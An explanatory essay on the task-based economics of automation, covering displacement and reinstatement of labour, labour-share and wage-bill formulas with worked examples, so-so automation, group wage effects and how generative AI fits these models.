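# Automation and New Tasks: How Technology Displaces and Reinstates Labour, and What AI Is Doing in Firms

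## What does it mean to describe a firm's work as tasks?

The task-based approach in economics treats the production of any good or service as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines, and traces how new technology changes that division of work. Economists use it to explain changes in wages, employment and inequality, and more recently to study how artificial intelligence (AI) affects work. Much current research builds on a version by Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Yale. In their account, automation moves tasks from people to machines, while other innovations create new tasks that people do better than machines. The demand for labour depends on the balance between the two, and on how much each adds to productivity.

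### Tasks, jobs and who performs them

A task is a unit of work needed to make a product. In *Tasks at work* (2025), Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo use the smartphone as an example. To make and sell one, firms have to design it, make the chip, battery, camera, screen and sensors, assemble them, check the quality, track stock, run the back office, and handle marketing, transport and retail. Most of these tasks can be done by different kinds of workers or by machines. Craft workers can assemble phones, and so can low-skilled workers, people working with computerised equipment, and robots. Economists call the machines, software and AI systems "capital".

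A job is a bundle of tasks. *Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018) gives the example of a taxi driver, who drives the car, makes commitments to passengers and collects fares. A self-driving car takes over only the driving, yet the driver may lose the whole job. Cash machines took over much of what bank tellers did, although they could neither verify a signature nor make conversation. So a machine can eliminate a job without performing every task in it, or it can take over a task and change what the remaining job involves.

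In *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, Autor (2013) reports that most of the change in the tasks people did in Germany between 1979 and 1999 took place within detailed occupations, so job titles don't show much of it. Movement of workers between occupations explained less. Autor also distinguishes tasks from skills, which are the abilities workers apply to tasks in exchange for wages. The distinction matters because the tasks done by workers with a given skill can change. For example, airport kiosks now hand out boarding passes, and gate agents spend more of their time rebooking passengers.

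Whether a person or a machine performs a task depends on cost as well as technical ability. Autor gives the example of the carmaker Nissan, which used robots heavily in Japan but sparingly in India, where wages were about a tenth of the Japanese level. Suppose a robot makes a weld for 1 dollar in either country, while a worker's weld costs 3 dollars in Japan and 30 cents in India. Nissan would then use the robot in Japan and the worker in India. People have a comparative advantage in the tasks where they are most productive relative to machines. Given these differences in productivity, firms assign each task to whichever costs less at current prices. The division of work between people and machines therefore shifts when machines improve, and also when wages or equipment prices change.

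### The quantities economists measure

Suppose a phone maker sells 500 million dollars' worth of phones a year and pays other firms 300 million for parts and services. The difference, 200 million, is its value added. If it employs 2,000 people at an average of 60,000 dollars a year, its wage bill is 120 million. The wage bill is a convenient measure of labour demand because it falls whether weaker demand lowers pay or reduces jobs. The labour share is the part of value added that workers receive, here 60 percent.

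The wage bill and the labour share can move in opposite directions. If value added grew to 250 million and the wage bill to 130 million, workers would earn more in total than before, but their share would fall to 52 percent.

Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If the same people and machines produce 5 percent more phones, total factor productivity has risen by 5 percent. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms replace one input or task with another when relative costs change. If labour becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to capital and firms respond by using 5 percent more capital per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5. The elasticity between tasks is often low, because a phone still needs a screen even if its battery becomes cheaper.

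### Why the older production function cannot represent a robot

Most economic models of technology do without tasks. They begin with a production function for the whole economy,

$$Y = F(A_K K,\; A_L L),$$

in which $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital and $L$ is labour. The terms $A_K$ and $A_L$ stand for factor-augmenting technology, which makes capital or labour more productive at what it already does. Doubling $A_K$ has the same effect on output as doubling the number of machines.

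If the phone maker installs a robot that does its assemblers' work, nothing in the equation represents that change. As Autor points out, this kind of function equates what an input is with what it does, so neither labour nor capital can ever take over the other's work. An economist can include the robot only by raising $A_K$. But $A_K$ multiplies all capital, so the robot enters the model as if every lorry, server and milling machine had become a little more productive.

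That choice decides the answer in advance. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, assume competitive labour markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the inputs give twice the output. They hold the amounts of labour and capital fixed and derive the response of the wage $W$ to better capital:

$$\frac{d\ln W}{d\ln A_K} = \frac{s_K}{\varepsilon_{KL}}.$$

Here $s_K$ is capital's share of income and $\varepsilon_{KL}$ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Both are positive, so better capital always raises wages. Under constant returns, more effective capital makes an additional hour of labour worth more. With a capital share of 0.35 and an elasticity of 0.7, a 1 percent improvement in capital raises the wage by 0.5 percent. It also raises the labour share slightly, from 65 percent to about 65.1 percent.

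Some economists have instead modelled automation as a rise in $A_L$, because they think machines make workers more productive. The wage response is then $1 - s_K/\varepsilon_{KL}$, which is negative only if the elasticity $\varepsilon_{KL}$ is smaller than capital's share $s_K$. Most estimates put the elasticity between 0.5 and 1 and the share between 0.3 and 0.4, so wages rise in this case too. The form of the older function therefore rules out a fall in wages for realistic values, but evidence should settle whether a robot can lower the wage.

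The task-based model changes the equation at the level of the single task. For any task $i$ that machines are able to perform, output is

$$y(i) = \eta(i)k(i) + \gamma(i)l(i),$$

where $k(i)$ and $l(i)$ are the capital and labour in that task, and $\eta(i)$ and $\gamma(i)$ are their productivities. The plus sign means that either can do the whole task alone. Where machines cannot yet do the work, the capital term is missing. Automation adds it to tasks that lacked it.

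The difference this makes is easiest to see when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one. If machines can perform a fraction $I$ of all tasks, and do so more cheaply than people, total output becomes

$$Y = B\left(\frac{K}{I}\right)^{I}\left(\frac{L}{1-I}\right)^{1-I},$$

where $B$ collects the productivities of people and machines in their respective tasks. Labour's share of income is $1-I$. If machines perform 40 percent of tasks, workers receive 60 percent of income, and if machines take over another 5 percent of tasks, workers receive 55. A better machine in a task that machines already perform raises $B$ and leaves the shares alone. The matching older function is $(A_K K)^{\alpha}(A_L L)^{1-\alpha}$. There both technology terms simply multiply out to the front, and the exponent $\alpha$ never moves, so no mixture of the two can imitate automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo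 show that the point holds for other elasticities too: automation always changes the weights on capital and labour in the production function.

A defender of the older function could change those weights by hand, but Acemoglu and colleagues reply that the function gives no basis for choosing which ones to change, or by how much. In the task model, the change follows from which tasks machines take over, and researchers can at least try to observe that.

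### From Zeira to Acemoglu and Restrepo

Nakamura and Zeira trace the first task-based model to David Champernowne in 1961. Modern task-based models start with *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998), which studies inventions that reduce the labour a producer needs but increase the capital. Producers adopt these inventions only where productivity, and with it the wage, is high enough to make the machine worth buying. Zeira used this to explain why income differences between countries are so large and last so long.

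The model implies that if machines take over one task after another and no new tasks are created for workers, the labour share goes to zero in the long run. Nakamura and Zeira acknowledge this implication, which is awkward because no economy has behaved that way.

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) examined which tasks machines take over. They began with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions on punched cards. They argued that computers were still doing the same kind of thing, carrying out stored instructions quickly and exactly. They therefore called a task "routine" if a machine could accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. Many ordinary tasks don't meet this definition because, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "We can know more than we can tell," and the people who do these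 tasks cannot state the rules.

Sorting tasks by whether they were routine, and by whether they were mental or manual, gave four groups, each with a prediction about computers.

| | Routine tasks | Nonroutine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic and interactive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace workers. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing others. Computers make workers more productive. |
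| Manual | Picking, sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace workers. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers have little effect. |

"Routine" here means that a machine can be programmed to do the work, not that a person finds it repetitive. Mopping a floor is monotonous for a janitor, but it requires a kind of vision and adjustment that programmers did not know how to specify. The difference showed up in a survey by Autor that asked Americans how much of their day they spent on short, repetitive tasks. Cleaners, guards and food workers reported about as much as clerks did.

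To test the predictions, Autor, Levy and Murnane matched a US government handbook of job requirements with census and survey data from 1960 to 1998. They scored each kind of task against its 1960 distribution, with the 1960 average at the 50th percentile. By 1998 the average had risen to the 62nd percentile for nonroutine interactive tasks, such as managing and persuading, and fallen to the 44th for routine mental tasks. The shifts were largest in the industries that computerised fastest, and they were small in the 1960s, before computers were common. Industries choose whether to computerise, so this pattern does not prove that computers caused the shifts. But it also appeared among men and women separately and at every level of education, which makes it hard to attribute to a changing workforce.

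*Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (Acemoglu and Autor, 2011) turned these ideas into a general model. In its model, low-, middle- and high-skill workers compete with one another and with machines for a continuous range of tasks, and who does each task depends on wages and costs. When machines take over tasks from middle-skill workers, those workers move into work that suits them less well, and their wages can fall while total output rises.

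The model still had no way for work to flow back to people. *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), by Acemoglu and Restrepo, added one by letting the economy create new tasks alongside automation, so labour need not dwindle away as it did in Zeira's model. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), also by Acemoglu and Restrepo, provided a way to measure both automation and the creation of new tasks. It introduced the task content of production, meaning the division of tasks between labour and capital, adjusted for how productive each is in them, and showed how to infer changes in it from ordinary industry statistics.

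### Generative AI in these terms

Autor, Levy and Murnane saw the need for explicit instructions as the limit on what computers could do. They mentioned neural networks, programs that learn patterns from data, only in a footnote, as a technology that had played little part in the computer revolution until then.

Generative AI has removed that limit for a large class of work. These systems learn to produce text, code and images from very large numbers of examples, so nobody has to write down the rules for a good legal brief before a system can draft one. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, consider it likely that AI will automate core roles in translation, coding and medical diagnosis, the last of which the 2003 table classed as nonroutine. In task terms, generative AI is capital that can perform language, coding and analytical tasks that programmers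 could not have reduced to rules for earlier software.

A system that can perform a task may still not replace the worker who does it. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a tool meant to replace a worker has to be nearly flawless, whereas one that assists a worker can be useful despite many faults, as a stethoscope is to a doctor. How far this protects a task from automation depends on how serious a mistake would be and how reliable the systems become, and their reliability is changing quickly.

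Generative AI is also hard to reconcile with one of the model's simplifications. The task equation has either a person or a machine do the whole of a task, which Acemoglu and colleagues defend by arguing that a worker's tools and a machine's operators usually account for a small part of the cost. An employee who asks a chatbot for a draft and then spends half an hour correcting it does not fit that description well. Researchers can split this work into drafting, which the machine does, and instructing and checking, which the person does, but then the number of tasks depends partly on how they split it.

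An AI system bought for the phone maker's customer support desk could have several different effects. If it answers customers by itself, the firm has automated a task. If it suggests replies and the agents still do the answering, it has made them more productive at a task they already had. It might instead replace older software that sorted incoming messages, in which case better capital has replaced older capital. The firm may also need people for work nobody did before, such as testing the system's answers and tracing its errors. These effects depend on which tasks the system takes from people and which it creates for them, so they can't be inferred from the product's name or the fact that the firm bought it.

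## When does automation lower the demand for labour, and when does it raise it?

Automation raises the demand for labour if machines are much cheaper than the workers they replace, but can lower it if the machines are only a little cheaper. Firms have a reason to automate in both cases. How much cheaper the machines must be to raise demand depends on the labour share, how readily the economy can produce more machines, and which other tasks the displaced workers can do.

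### One industry as a line of tasks

In their 2019 model, Acemoglu and Restrepo place an industry's tasks on a line from $N-1$ to $N$. People's advantage over machines increases from left to right. In shirt-making, spinning and weaving might lie towards the left and designing next year's collection towards the right. A boundary, $I$, marks how far automation has come. Machines can perform the tasks to its left, and only people can perform the rest.

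Automation moves $I$ to the right, and creating new tasks moves $N$ to the right. The line always has a length of one, so the leftmost tasks drop out when $N$ moves, as when a firm abandons an old process.

Let $W$ be the wage and $R$ the rental rate, which is the cost of using a unit of capital for a given period. In task $z$, a unit of labour produces $A_L\gamma_L(z)$ and a unit of capital produces $A_K\gamma_K(z)$. One unit of the task therefore costs

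$$c_L(z)=\frac{W}{A_L\gamma_L(z)} \quad\text{with labour, and}\quad c_K(z)=\frac{R}{A_K\gamma_K(z)} \quad\text{with capital.}$$

Firms automate the task at the boundary, $I$, if it costs less to do with capital than with labour, $c_K(I)<c_L(I)$. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that this holds and that new tasks done by people cost less than the old machine tasks they replace, so firms adopt both automation and new tasks at once.

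The industry combines the output $Y(z)$ of each task into its total output, with a constant elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ between tasks:

$$Y=\left(\int_{N-1}^{N}Y(z)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}dz\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

Firms spread their capital over the tasks to the left of $I$ and their labour over those to the right. Adding up the tasks gives

$$Y=\Pi\left[(1-\Gamma)^{\frac1\sigma}(A_KK)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\Gamma^{\frac1\sigma}(A_LL)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

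where

$$\Gamma(I,N)=\frac{\int_I^N\gamma_L(z)^{\sigma-1}dz}{\int_{N-1}^{I}\gamma_K(z)^{\sigma-1}dz+\int_I^N\gamma_L(z)^{\sigma-1}dz}.$$

The weight on labour, $\Gamma$, is the task content of production. $\Pi$ is the overall level of productivity, which also changes when tasks move between people and machines. When $\sigma$ is 1, $\Gamma$ equals $N-I$, the fraction of tasks that people perform.

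### Why the labour share always falls

Workers receive the following share of the industry's value added:

$$s_L=\frac{\Gamma\,(W/A_L)^{1-\sigma}}{\Gamma\,(W/A_L)^{1-\sigma}+(1-\Gamma)(R/A_K)^{1-\sigma}}.$$

When $I$ moves right, the range of tasks in labour's integral shrinks and the range in capital's integral grows, so $\Gamma$ falls. At given wages and rental rates, the labour share must fall with it. Wages and rental rates will also react, and one might expect that reaction to undo the fall if firms can easily substitute one task for another. It doesn't. With the amounts of capital and labour fixed, the full change is

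$$d\ln s_L=\frac{1}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{1-s_L}{1-\Gamma}\,d\ln\Gamma.$$

Every factor that multiplies $d\ln\Gamma$ is positive, so the elasticity affects only the size of the fall. At an elasticity of 0.8, for example, the fall is 1.25 times as large as it would be if wages and rental rates did not change.

The evidence on earlier technologies generally agrees with this prediction. Restrepo reviewed the research on automation and found wide qualitative support for displacement effects. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies of firms in Denmark, France and the Netherlands in which robot adoption was associated with lower labour shares.

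### What happens to the wage bill

The wage bill is value added times the labour share. Its percentage change is therefore roughly the sum of two others, the rise in value added (the productivity effect) and the fall in the labour share (the displacement effect). With capital and labour fixed, and the price of the industry's product set to 1, Acemoglu and Restrepo derive this productivity effect from a small move in the boundary:

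$$\frac{d\ln Y}{dI}=\frac{1}{\sigma-1}\left[c_K(I)^{1-\sigma}-c_L(I)^{1-\sigma}\right].$$

The gain comes entirely from the difference in cost between labour and capital in the newly automated tasks. As $\sigma$ approaches 1, the expression tends to $\ln(c_L/c_K)$.

Suppose, for illustration, that an economy has fixed amounts of capital and labour, an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, and a labour share of 60 percent. People therefore perform 60 percent of tasks and machines perform 40 percent. If machines take over another 1 percent of all tasks, the labour share falls to 59 percent, a drop of about 1.67 percent.

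Suppose labour costs 1.2 times as much as the machine in those tasks. The logarithm of 1.2 is about 0.18, and the change affects 1 percent of all tasks, so output rises by about 0.18 percent. The wage bill falls by about 1.5 percent, from 600 billion dollars to about 591 billion if the economy's output was 1,000 billion.

If labour costs 10 times as much as the machine, output rises by about 2.3 percent. The labour share falls by the same amount as before, but the wage bill grows by about 0.6 percent, to roughly 604 billion.

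The wage bill stays the same when the two effects are equal:

$$0.01\times\ln\frac{c_L}{c_K}=\frac{0.01}{0.6},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{c_L}{c_K}=e^{1/0.6}\approx5.3.$$

The 0.01 cancels, so the break-even ratio is the same however many tasks machines take over, as long as the number is small. The ratio rises as the labour share falls, from about 4.2 at a labour share of 70 percent to about 7.4 at 50 percent, because workers with fewer tasks to begin with lose a larger part of their income when machines take over the same number.

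Suppose people take on new tasks equal to 1 percent of the total, replacing old machine tasks that cost 1.2 times as much. Output rises by 0.18 percent, as it did with the cheaper form of automation, but this time the labour share rises too.

| Change affecting 1 percent of tasks | Output | Labour share | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, labour costs 1.2 times as much as the machine | +0.18% | −1.67% | −1.5% |
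| Automation, labour costs 10 times as much as the machine | +2.3% | −1.67% | +0.6% |
| New tasks, the old machine task costs 1.2 times as much | +0.18% | +1.67% | +1.85% |

If the changes in the first and last rows happen together, the labour share stays at 60 percent and the wage bill grows by about 0.36 percent, in line with output.

A lower wage bill can mean lower pay or fewer jobs, depending on how many people still want to work at a lower wage. In the 2018 version of the model with capital fixed, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that automation reduces employment and the labour share, and may reduce wages.

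### So-so automation

A cost-minimising firm will adopt a machine once the ratio of labour cost to machine cost exceeds 1. In the example, the wage bill rises only if the ratio exceeds 5.3. Between those two values, automation saves the firm money and lowers the wage bill. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies with such small savings "so-so", and argue that these threaten labour demand, rather than the "brilliant" ones that people usually worry about. A so-so machine replaces workers in just as many tasks as a brilliant one but makes the product only slightly cheaper.

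The same machine can be so-so in one country and not in another, because the saving also depends on the wage. In the earlier example of robot welding, a weld cost 1 dollar by robot and 3 dollars by a Japanese worker. The robot saves the firm money, but at a labour share of 60 percent, a cost ratio of 3 is below the break-even point for the wage bill. If labour became scarce enough to push the cost of a worker's weld to 6 dollars, the same robot would raise the wage bill. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this may be one reason automation could have different effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is ageing rapidly, than in the United States.

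A technology can also stop being so-so after firms have adopted it. Once a machine performs a task, improving the machine displaces no more workers from that task. Suppose labour at first costs 1.2 times as much as the machines in the example, and the machines later improve until labour would cost 10 times as much. The wage bill first falls by 1.5 percent and then rises by about 2.1 percent. The same could happen with a customer service system that is barely cheaper than the people it replaced, as its running costs fall, unless the same improvements also let it take over further tasks.

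When automation affects one industry more than others, it also changes each industry's share of the economy. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the resulting change in labour demand the composition effect. If 1 percent of GDP moves from an industry with a labour share of 40 percent to one with a labour share of 70 percent, workers gain 0.3 percent of GDP. In an economy with an overall labour share of 60 percent, that raises the wage bill by 0.5 percent. The effect is negative if spending moves the other way.

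### How better tools differ from automation

Factor-augmenting technology leaves $\Gamma$ unchanged. It has a productivity effect, but instead of a displacement effect it has a substitution effect: spending shifts between the tasks of labour and those of capital as their relative prices change. With capital and labour fixed, the two effects add up to the wage responses given earlier:

$$\frac{d\ln(WL)}{d\ln A_K}=(1-s_L)+\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}(1-s_L),$$

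$$\frac{d\ln(WL)}{d\ln A_L}=s_L-\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}(1-s_L).$$

In each line, the first term is the productivity effect and the second is the substitution effect. Suppose the labour share is 60 percent and the elasticity is 0.8. If capital becomes 1 percent more productive, output rises by 0.4 percent. Capital's tasks also become cheaper, and because tasks are hard to substitute for one another, a slightly smaller share of spending goes to them. This shift adds 0.1 percent to the wage bill, which rises by 0.5 percent in total. If labour becomes 1 percent more productive, output rises by 0.6 percent, but spending shifts slightly away from labour's tasks. This shift lowers the wage bill by 0.1 percent, so the total increase is again 0.5 percent.

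The substitution effect is small because the elasticity is close to 1. Labour-augmenting technology would have to make workers nearly 17 percent more productive at every task to lower the labour share by 1.67 percent, as automating 1 percent of tasks did above. That would raise output by about 10 percent, whereas automation raised it by only 0.18 percent. A large fall in the labour share alongside slow productivity growth is therefore hard to attribute to labour-augmenting technology.

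### Where the extra machines come from

The worked example held capital fixed. Machines for the newly automated tasks therefore had to come from tasks that were already automated, which made capital scarcer and raised the rental rate. Capital's share of income rose from 40 to 41 percent, so capital owners' income grew by about 2.7 percent while workers' pay fell by 1.5 percent.

With competitive markets and constant returns to scale, a product sells for what it costs to make. Any gain in total factor productivity (TFP) therefore has to go to workers or to the owners of capital:

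$$s_L\,d\ln W+s_K\,d\ln R=d\ln\text{TFP},$$

where $s_K$ is capital's share of income. In the example, the left side is $0.6\times(-1.5)+0.4\times2.7$, or about 0.18 percent.

In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu and colleagues instead assume that firms can obtain any number of machines at a constant cost, so $R$ can't rise. If automation makes a product cheaper to produce, competing firms expand and bid up wages until workers receive the whole gain. The average wage must therefore rise by the productivity gain divided by the labour share.

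In the example with a cost ratio of 1.2, average pay rises by $0.18/0.6$, or about 0.3 percent, if capital is freely available. The labour share still falls by 1.67 percent, but firms add about 4.5 percent more capital, and output grows by about 2 percent instead of 0.18 percent. If capital is fixed, the same automation cuts average pay by 1.5 percent.

Assuming a fixed capital stock better fits the period soon after a technology arrives, before firms have had time to build or buy the machines. Assuming freely supplied capital better fits the long run, at least in a country that can borrow abroad. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, show that this choice matters for AI too, using a task model fitted to 2023 data for the European Union. In their main scenario, capital takes over a further 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent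 in public services, after allowing for any new tasks. Automating a task initially saves 20 percent of its cost. If capital is freely supplied, output grows by about 12 percent and wages rise. If the capital stock is fixed, wages fall. These results are not forecasts, because the amount of automation is assumed, and the model keeps everyone employed.

Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that rich countries already have enough capital for further automation to raise wages. The average wage is output per hour times the labour share, so a fall in the share raises wages if output per hour grows more than enough to offset it. They prove that, under constant returns, the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on capital per hour worked. They fit a production function to data from the United States and eleven other countries, and estimate that the labour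 share is above that level in all twelve. They also estimate that the falling labour share contributed about 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

Autor and Kausik's theorem is sound, but their estimate depends on the unit in which they count capital. If the elasticity between capital and labour is 1, the wage-maximising labour share in their function is $1/\ln k$, where $k$ is capital per hour worked. With 200 dollars of capital per hour, that share is about 19 percent, far below any of the actual shares. If we count the same capital in thousands of dollars, $k$ is 0.2, its logarithm is negative, and wages are highest at a labour share of 100 percent. This happens because they hold total factor productivity constant while they vary the labour share, and the meaning of "constant" changes with the unit. In the task model, the outcome depends on the cost of labour relative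 to the machine in the tasks that shift from one to the other, which is the same in any unit. Their finding is therefore weak evidence that further automation would raise wages. They also add that if the labour share falls because firms have gained market power, wages fall with it.

More capital or better machines may not be enough to keep wages growing. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), data make capital more productive over time. This raises wages, but it also leads firms to give machines more tasks, which crowds workers into the tasks that remain. If tasks are hard enough to substitute for one another, the two effects cancel exactly in the long run and wages stagnate. Wages keep growing if tasks are easier to substitute, since automation can then leave some of them to workers.

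### Which workers lose

So far all workers have been alike. Acemoglu and colleagues divide them into groups, for example by education, age and gender, and each group has its own strengths across tasks. Let $\delta_g$ be the fraction of group $g$'s tasks that machines take over, $y$ total output and $\lambda$ the elasticity of substitution between tasks (the $\sigma$ of the earlier model). If no group can do another group's tasks, the wage of group $g$ changes by

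$$d\ln w_g=\frac1\lambda\left(d\ln y-\delta_g\right).$$

Every group of workers benefits from higher output, but only the displaced group loses tasks. The difference is larger when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low, because the price of a task then falls sharply as displaced workers move into it.

A second equation fixes the average. If $s_g$ is the group's share of total income and $\pi_g$ the average saving in its automated tasks, then

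$$\sum_g s_g\,d\ln w_g=\sum_g s_g\,\delta_g\,\pi_g=d\ln\text{TFP}.$$

Here the productivity gain is divided as described earlier, but none of it goes to capital because the price of capital can't rise. This holds only if capital is freely supplied, markets are competitive and returns to scale are constant.

To apply both equations, let $\lambda$ approach 1 and split the workers in the running example into clerks, who receive 20 percent of total income, and other workers, who receive 40 percent. Machines take over 1 percent of all tasks, all previously done by clerks, so the clerks lose 5 percent of their tasks. With a cost ratio of 1.2 and freely supplied capital, output rises by about 2 percent. The clerks' wage falls by about 3 percent, the other workers' wage rises by about 2 percent, and the average wage rises by 0.3 percent.

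With a cost ratio of 10, the clerks gain about 0.5 percent, while everyone else gains 5.5 percent. The clerks break even at a ratio of about 7.4 and lose below it. So even with freely supplied capital, automation can be so-so for the group it displaces.

The 2019 result that automation may reduce labour demand is consistent with the 2025 result that the average wage always rises, because the two models make different assumptions about capital. In both models, a wage rises if the effect of output growth is larger than the effect of losing tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2019 model holds capital fixed, which limits output growth, so the loss of tasks can outweigh that growth for workers as a whole. In the 2025 model, capital is freely supplied, so output grows enough to raise the average wage, but wages may still fall for a group that loses far more tasks than others.

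The same reasoning applies to offshoring. If a phone maker moves its assembly to Vietnam instead of installing robots, its American assemblers are affected in the same way, provided that the United States pays for the imported work with exports.

Group wages also complicate the common view that technology is good for workers if it "augments" them. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a tool can lower the wages of the people who use it. If the tool raises group $g$'s productivity in its existing tasks by $a_g$, its wage changes by

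$$d\ln w_g=\frac1\lambda\left[d\ln y-(1-\lambda)a_g\right].$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the clerks become 10 percent more productive at everything they do. The economy uses their work in fairly fixed proportion to other work, so the price of clerical tasks drops steeply. The clerks' wage falls by about 3.3 percent, while other workers' wages rise by about 6.7 percent. New tasks avoid this drawback because they spread the group's labour over more kinds of work instead of increasing the supply of the same kind.

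### How the loss spreads

In practice, displaced clerks look for other work. They can take over some tasks from sales assistants, say, whose wages then come under pressure, and some of the sales assistants will in turn compete with other groups. Acemoglu and colleagues call these knock-on changes ripple effects, and sum them up in a table of numbers that they call the propagation matrix. Its entry $\theta_{gh}$ measures how strongly a change in demand for group $h$ affects the wage of group $g$, after all the rounds of competition. The wage equation becomes

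$$d\ln w_g=\sum_h\theta_{gh}\left(d\ln y-\delta_h\right).$$

If groups can't compete for one another's tasks, $\theta_{gg}$ equals $1/\lambda$ and all the other entries are zero, which gives back the simpler equation.

Competition for tasks spreads the loss across workers without changing the average wage change. In the example with the cost ratio of 1.2, clerks' wages fell by about 3 percent and everyone else's rose by about 2 percent, a gap of 5 percentage points. If competition halves that gap, clerks' wages fall by about 1.4 percent and everyone else's rise by about 1.1 percent. If clerks could do all other work as well as the people already doing it, both groups' wages would rise by the average of 0.3 percent.

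Acemoglu and colleagues find that, when capital is freely supplied, automation lowers a group's real wage only if three conditions all hold. The displacement must be concentrated on that group, its members must have difficulty taking over tasks from unaffected workers, and the cost saving must be small. If everyone loses tasks in the same proportion, all wages rise together, and a large enough saving raises all wages no matter how uneven the displacement is.

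Automation can also lower a group's wage without taking over any of its tasks. If clerks and sales assistants are close substitutes, automation that lowers clerks' wages will also lower sales assistants' wages, though never by more. Acemoglu and colleagues use this to explain how automating middle-skill work can depress pay at the bottom of the wage distribution. A study comparing clerks with sales assistants would then find little difference between them, even though automation had reduced the pay of both.

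## What are new tasks, and why might an economy keep creating them?

A new task is one that did not exist before and in which people have the advantage over machines. It may come from a new product or service, a new way of organising production, or a finer division of labour in which a specialist takes over part of an older job. Displaced workers who move into existing tasks compete with the people already doing them, and new tasks give both groups other work.

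The X-ray machine created the occupation of radiology. Before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, doctors had no images of the inside of a living body to interpret. Hospitals that bought X-ray machines needed people to position patients, take the images and read them. When a hospital hires a second radiologist because more patients are coming, it has more work of the same kind. When it buys a scanner with sharper images, so that each radiologist reads more scans an hour, it has a better tool for an existing task. When it starts using live images to guide a needle during a biopsy, its staff have a new task.

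Management consulting is a less clear example of a new task. Acemoglu and colleagues include it because it depends on innovations in communication and design tools. But business owners took advice long before those tools existed, so the new part is at most the specialist work the tools made possible, such as comparing figures from a client's many branches. The same doubt applies to ride-hailing, another of their examples, since drivers took passengers across town before the app existed. They also accept that some new tasks owe little to technology, such as the sommelier's, whose rise they attribute to a growing taste for luxury.

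Rising demand can create new kinds of work as well as more of the existing work. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of solar power. As the industry grows, it needs more construction supervisors and also some who specialise in managing solar installations.

### How much a new task adds

Acemoglu and colleagues measure reinstatement by comparing a group's new tasks with the tasks it already has. Let $\mathcal{T}_g$ be the existing tasks of group $g$, $\mathcal{N}_g$ its new tasks, and $\psi_g(x)$ its productivity in task $x$. With $\lambda$ again the elasticity of substitution between tasks, reinstatement is

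$$d\ln\Gamma_g^{\text{new}}=\frac{\int_{\mathcal{N}_g}\psi_g(x)^{\lambda-1}dx}{\int_{\mathcal{T}_g}\psi_g(x)^{\lambda-1}dx}.$$

As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the productivity weights drop out and reinstatement depends only on the number of tasks. In that case, a group that has 200 equally important tasks and gains 10 more has a reinstatement of 5 percent.

Firms adopt a new task only if it yields a surplus. If the price of the final product is 1 and $A_g$ is the group's general productivity, the condition is

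$$\frac{w_g}{A_g\psi_g(x)}<1.$$

The left side is what a unit of the task costs when group $g$ does it. The product's price is a kind of average of the costs of all its tasks, so adding a task that costs less than this average makes the product cheaper. The size of the surplus is

$$\pi_g^{\text{new}}(x)=\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left[\left(\frac{w_g}{A_g\psi_g(x)}\right)^{\lambda-1}-1\right].$$

For $\lambda$ close to 1, this is the logarithm of the ratio of price to cost. If a task costs 80 cents and the product sells for a dollar, the surplus is about 0.22.

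The wage of group $g$ then changes by

$$d\ln w_g=\frac1\lambda\left(d\ln y-d\ln M+d\ln\Gamma_g^{\text{new}}\right),$$

where $y$ is output and $M$ is the number of tasks in the economy. $M$ appears because a larger number of tasks leaves less spending for each of them.

In the economy of the earlier examples, the labour share is 60 percent, capital is freely supplied and $\lambda$ is close to 1. Suppose people gain new tasks equal to 1 percent of the total, each with a surplus of 0.22. Machines go from performing 40 of every 100 tasks to 40 of every 101, so the labour share rises to about 60.4 percent. It rose to 61 percent in the earlier example because each new task replaced an old machine task, but here the old tasks remain. Productivity grows by 0.22 percent, and because the whole gain goes to workers, average pay rises by about 0.37 percent.

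A group that gets none of the new tasks can still lose. If the clerks, who receive 20 percent of income, get all of them and nobody else can do clerical work, the clerks' wage rises by about 3.7 percent and other workers' wages fall by about 1.3 percent. Other workers break even only if the new tasks cost about 37 cents on the dollar. Competition between the groups would narrow the gap.

New tasks raise the labour share only because people perform them. Machines can perform new tasks too, as when a new design for a part creates work for a computer-controlled cutting machine. Acemoglu and colleagues leave out new machine tasks because they consider them less important for the wage changes they study.

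### Why better tools may not raise pay

A tool that helps people with their existing tasks can lower their pay, because the price of those tasks falls. In the earlier example with $\lambda$ at 0.5, clerks who became 10 percent more productive lost about 10 percent of their pay relative to other workers. If they had instead gained new tasks equal to 10 percent of their existing ones, their relative pay would have risen by about 20 percent. With $\lambda$ above 1, firms would respond to cheaper clerical work by buying much more of it, so the better tool would also raise the clerks' relative pay.

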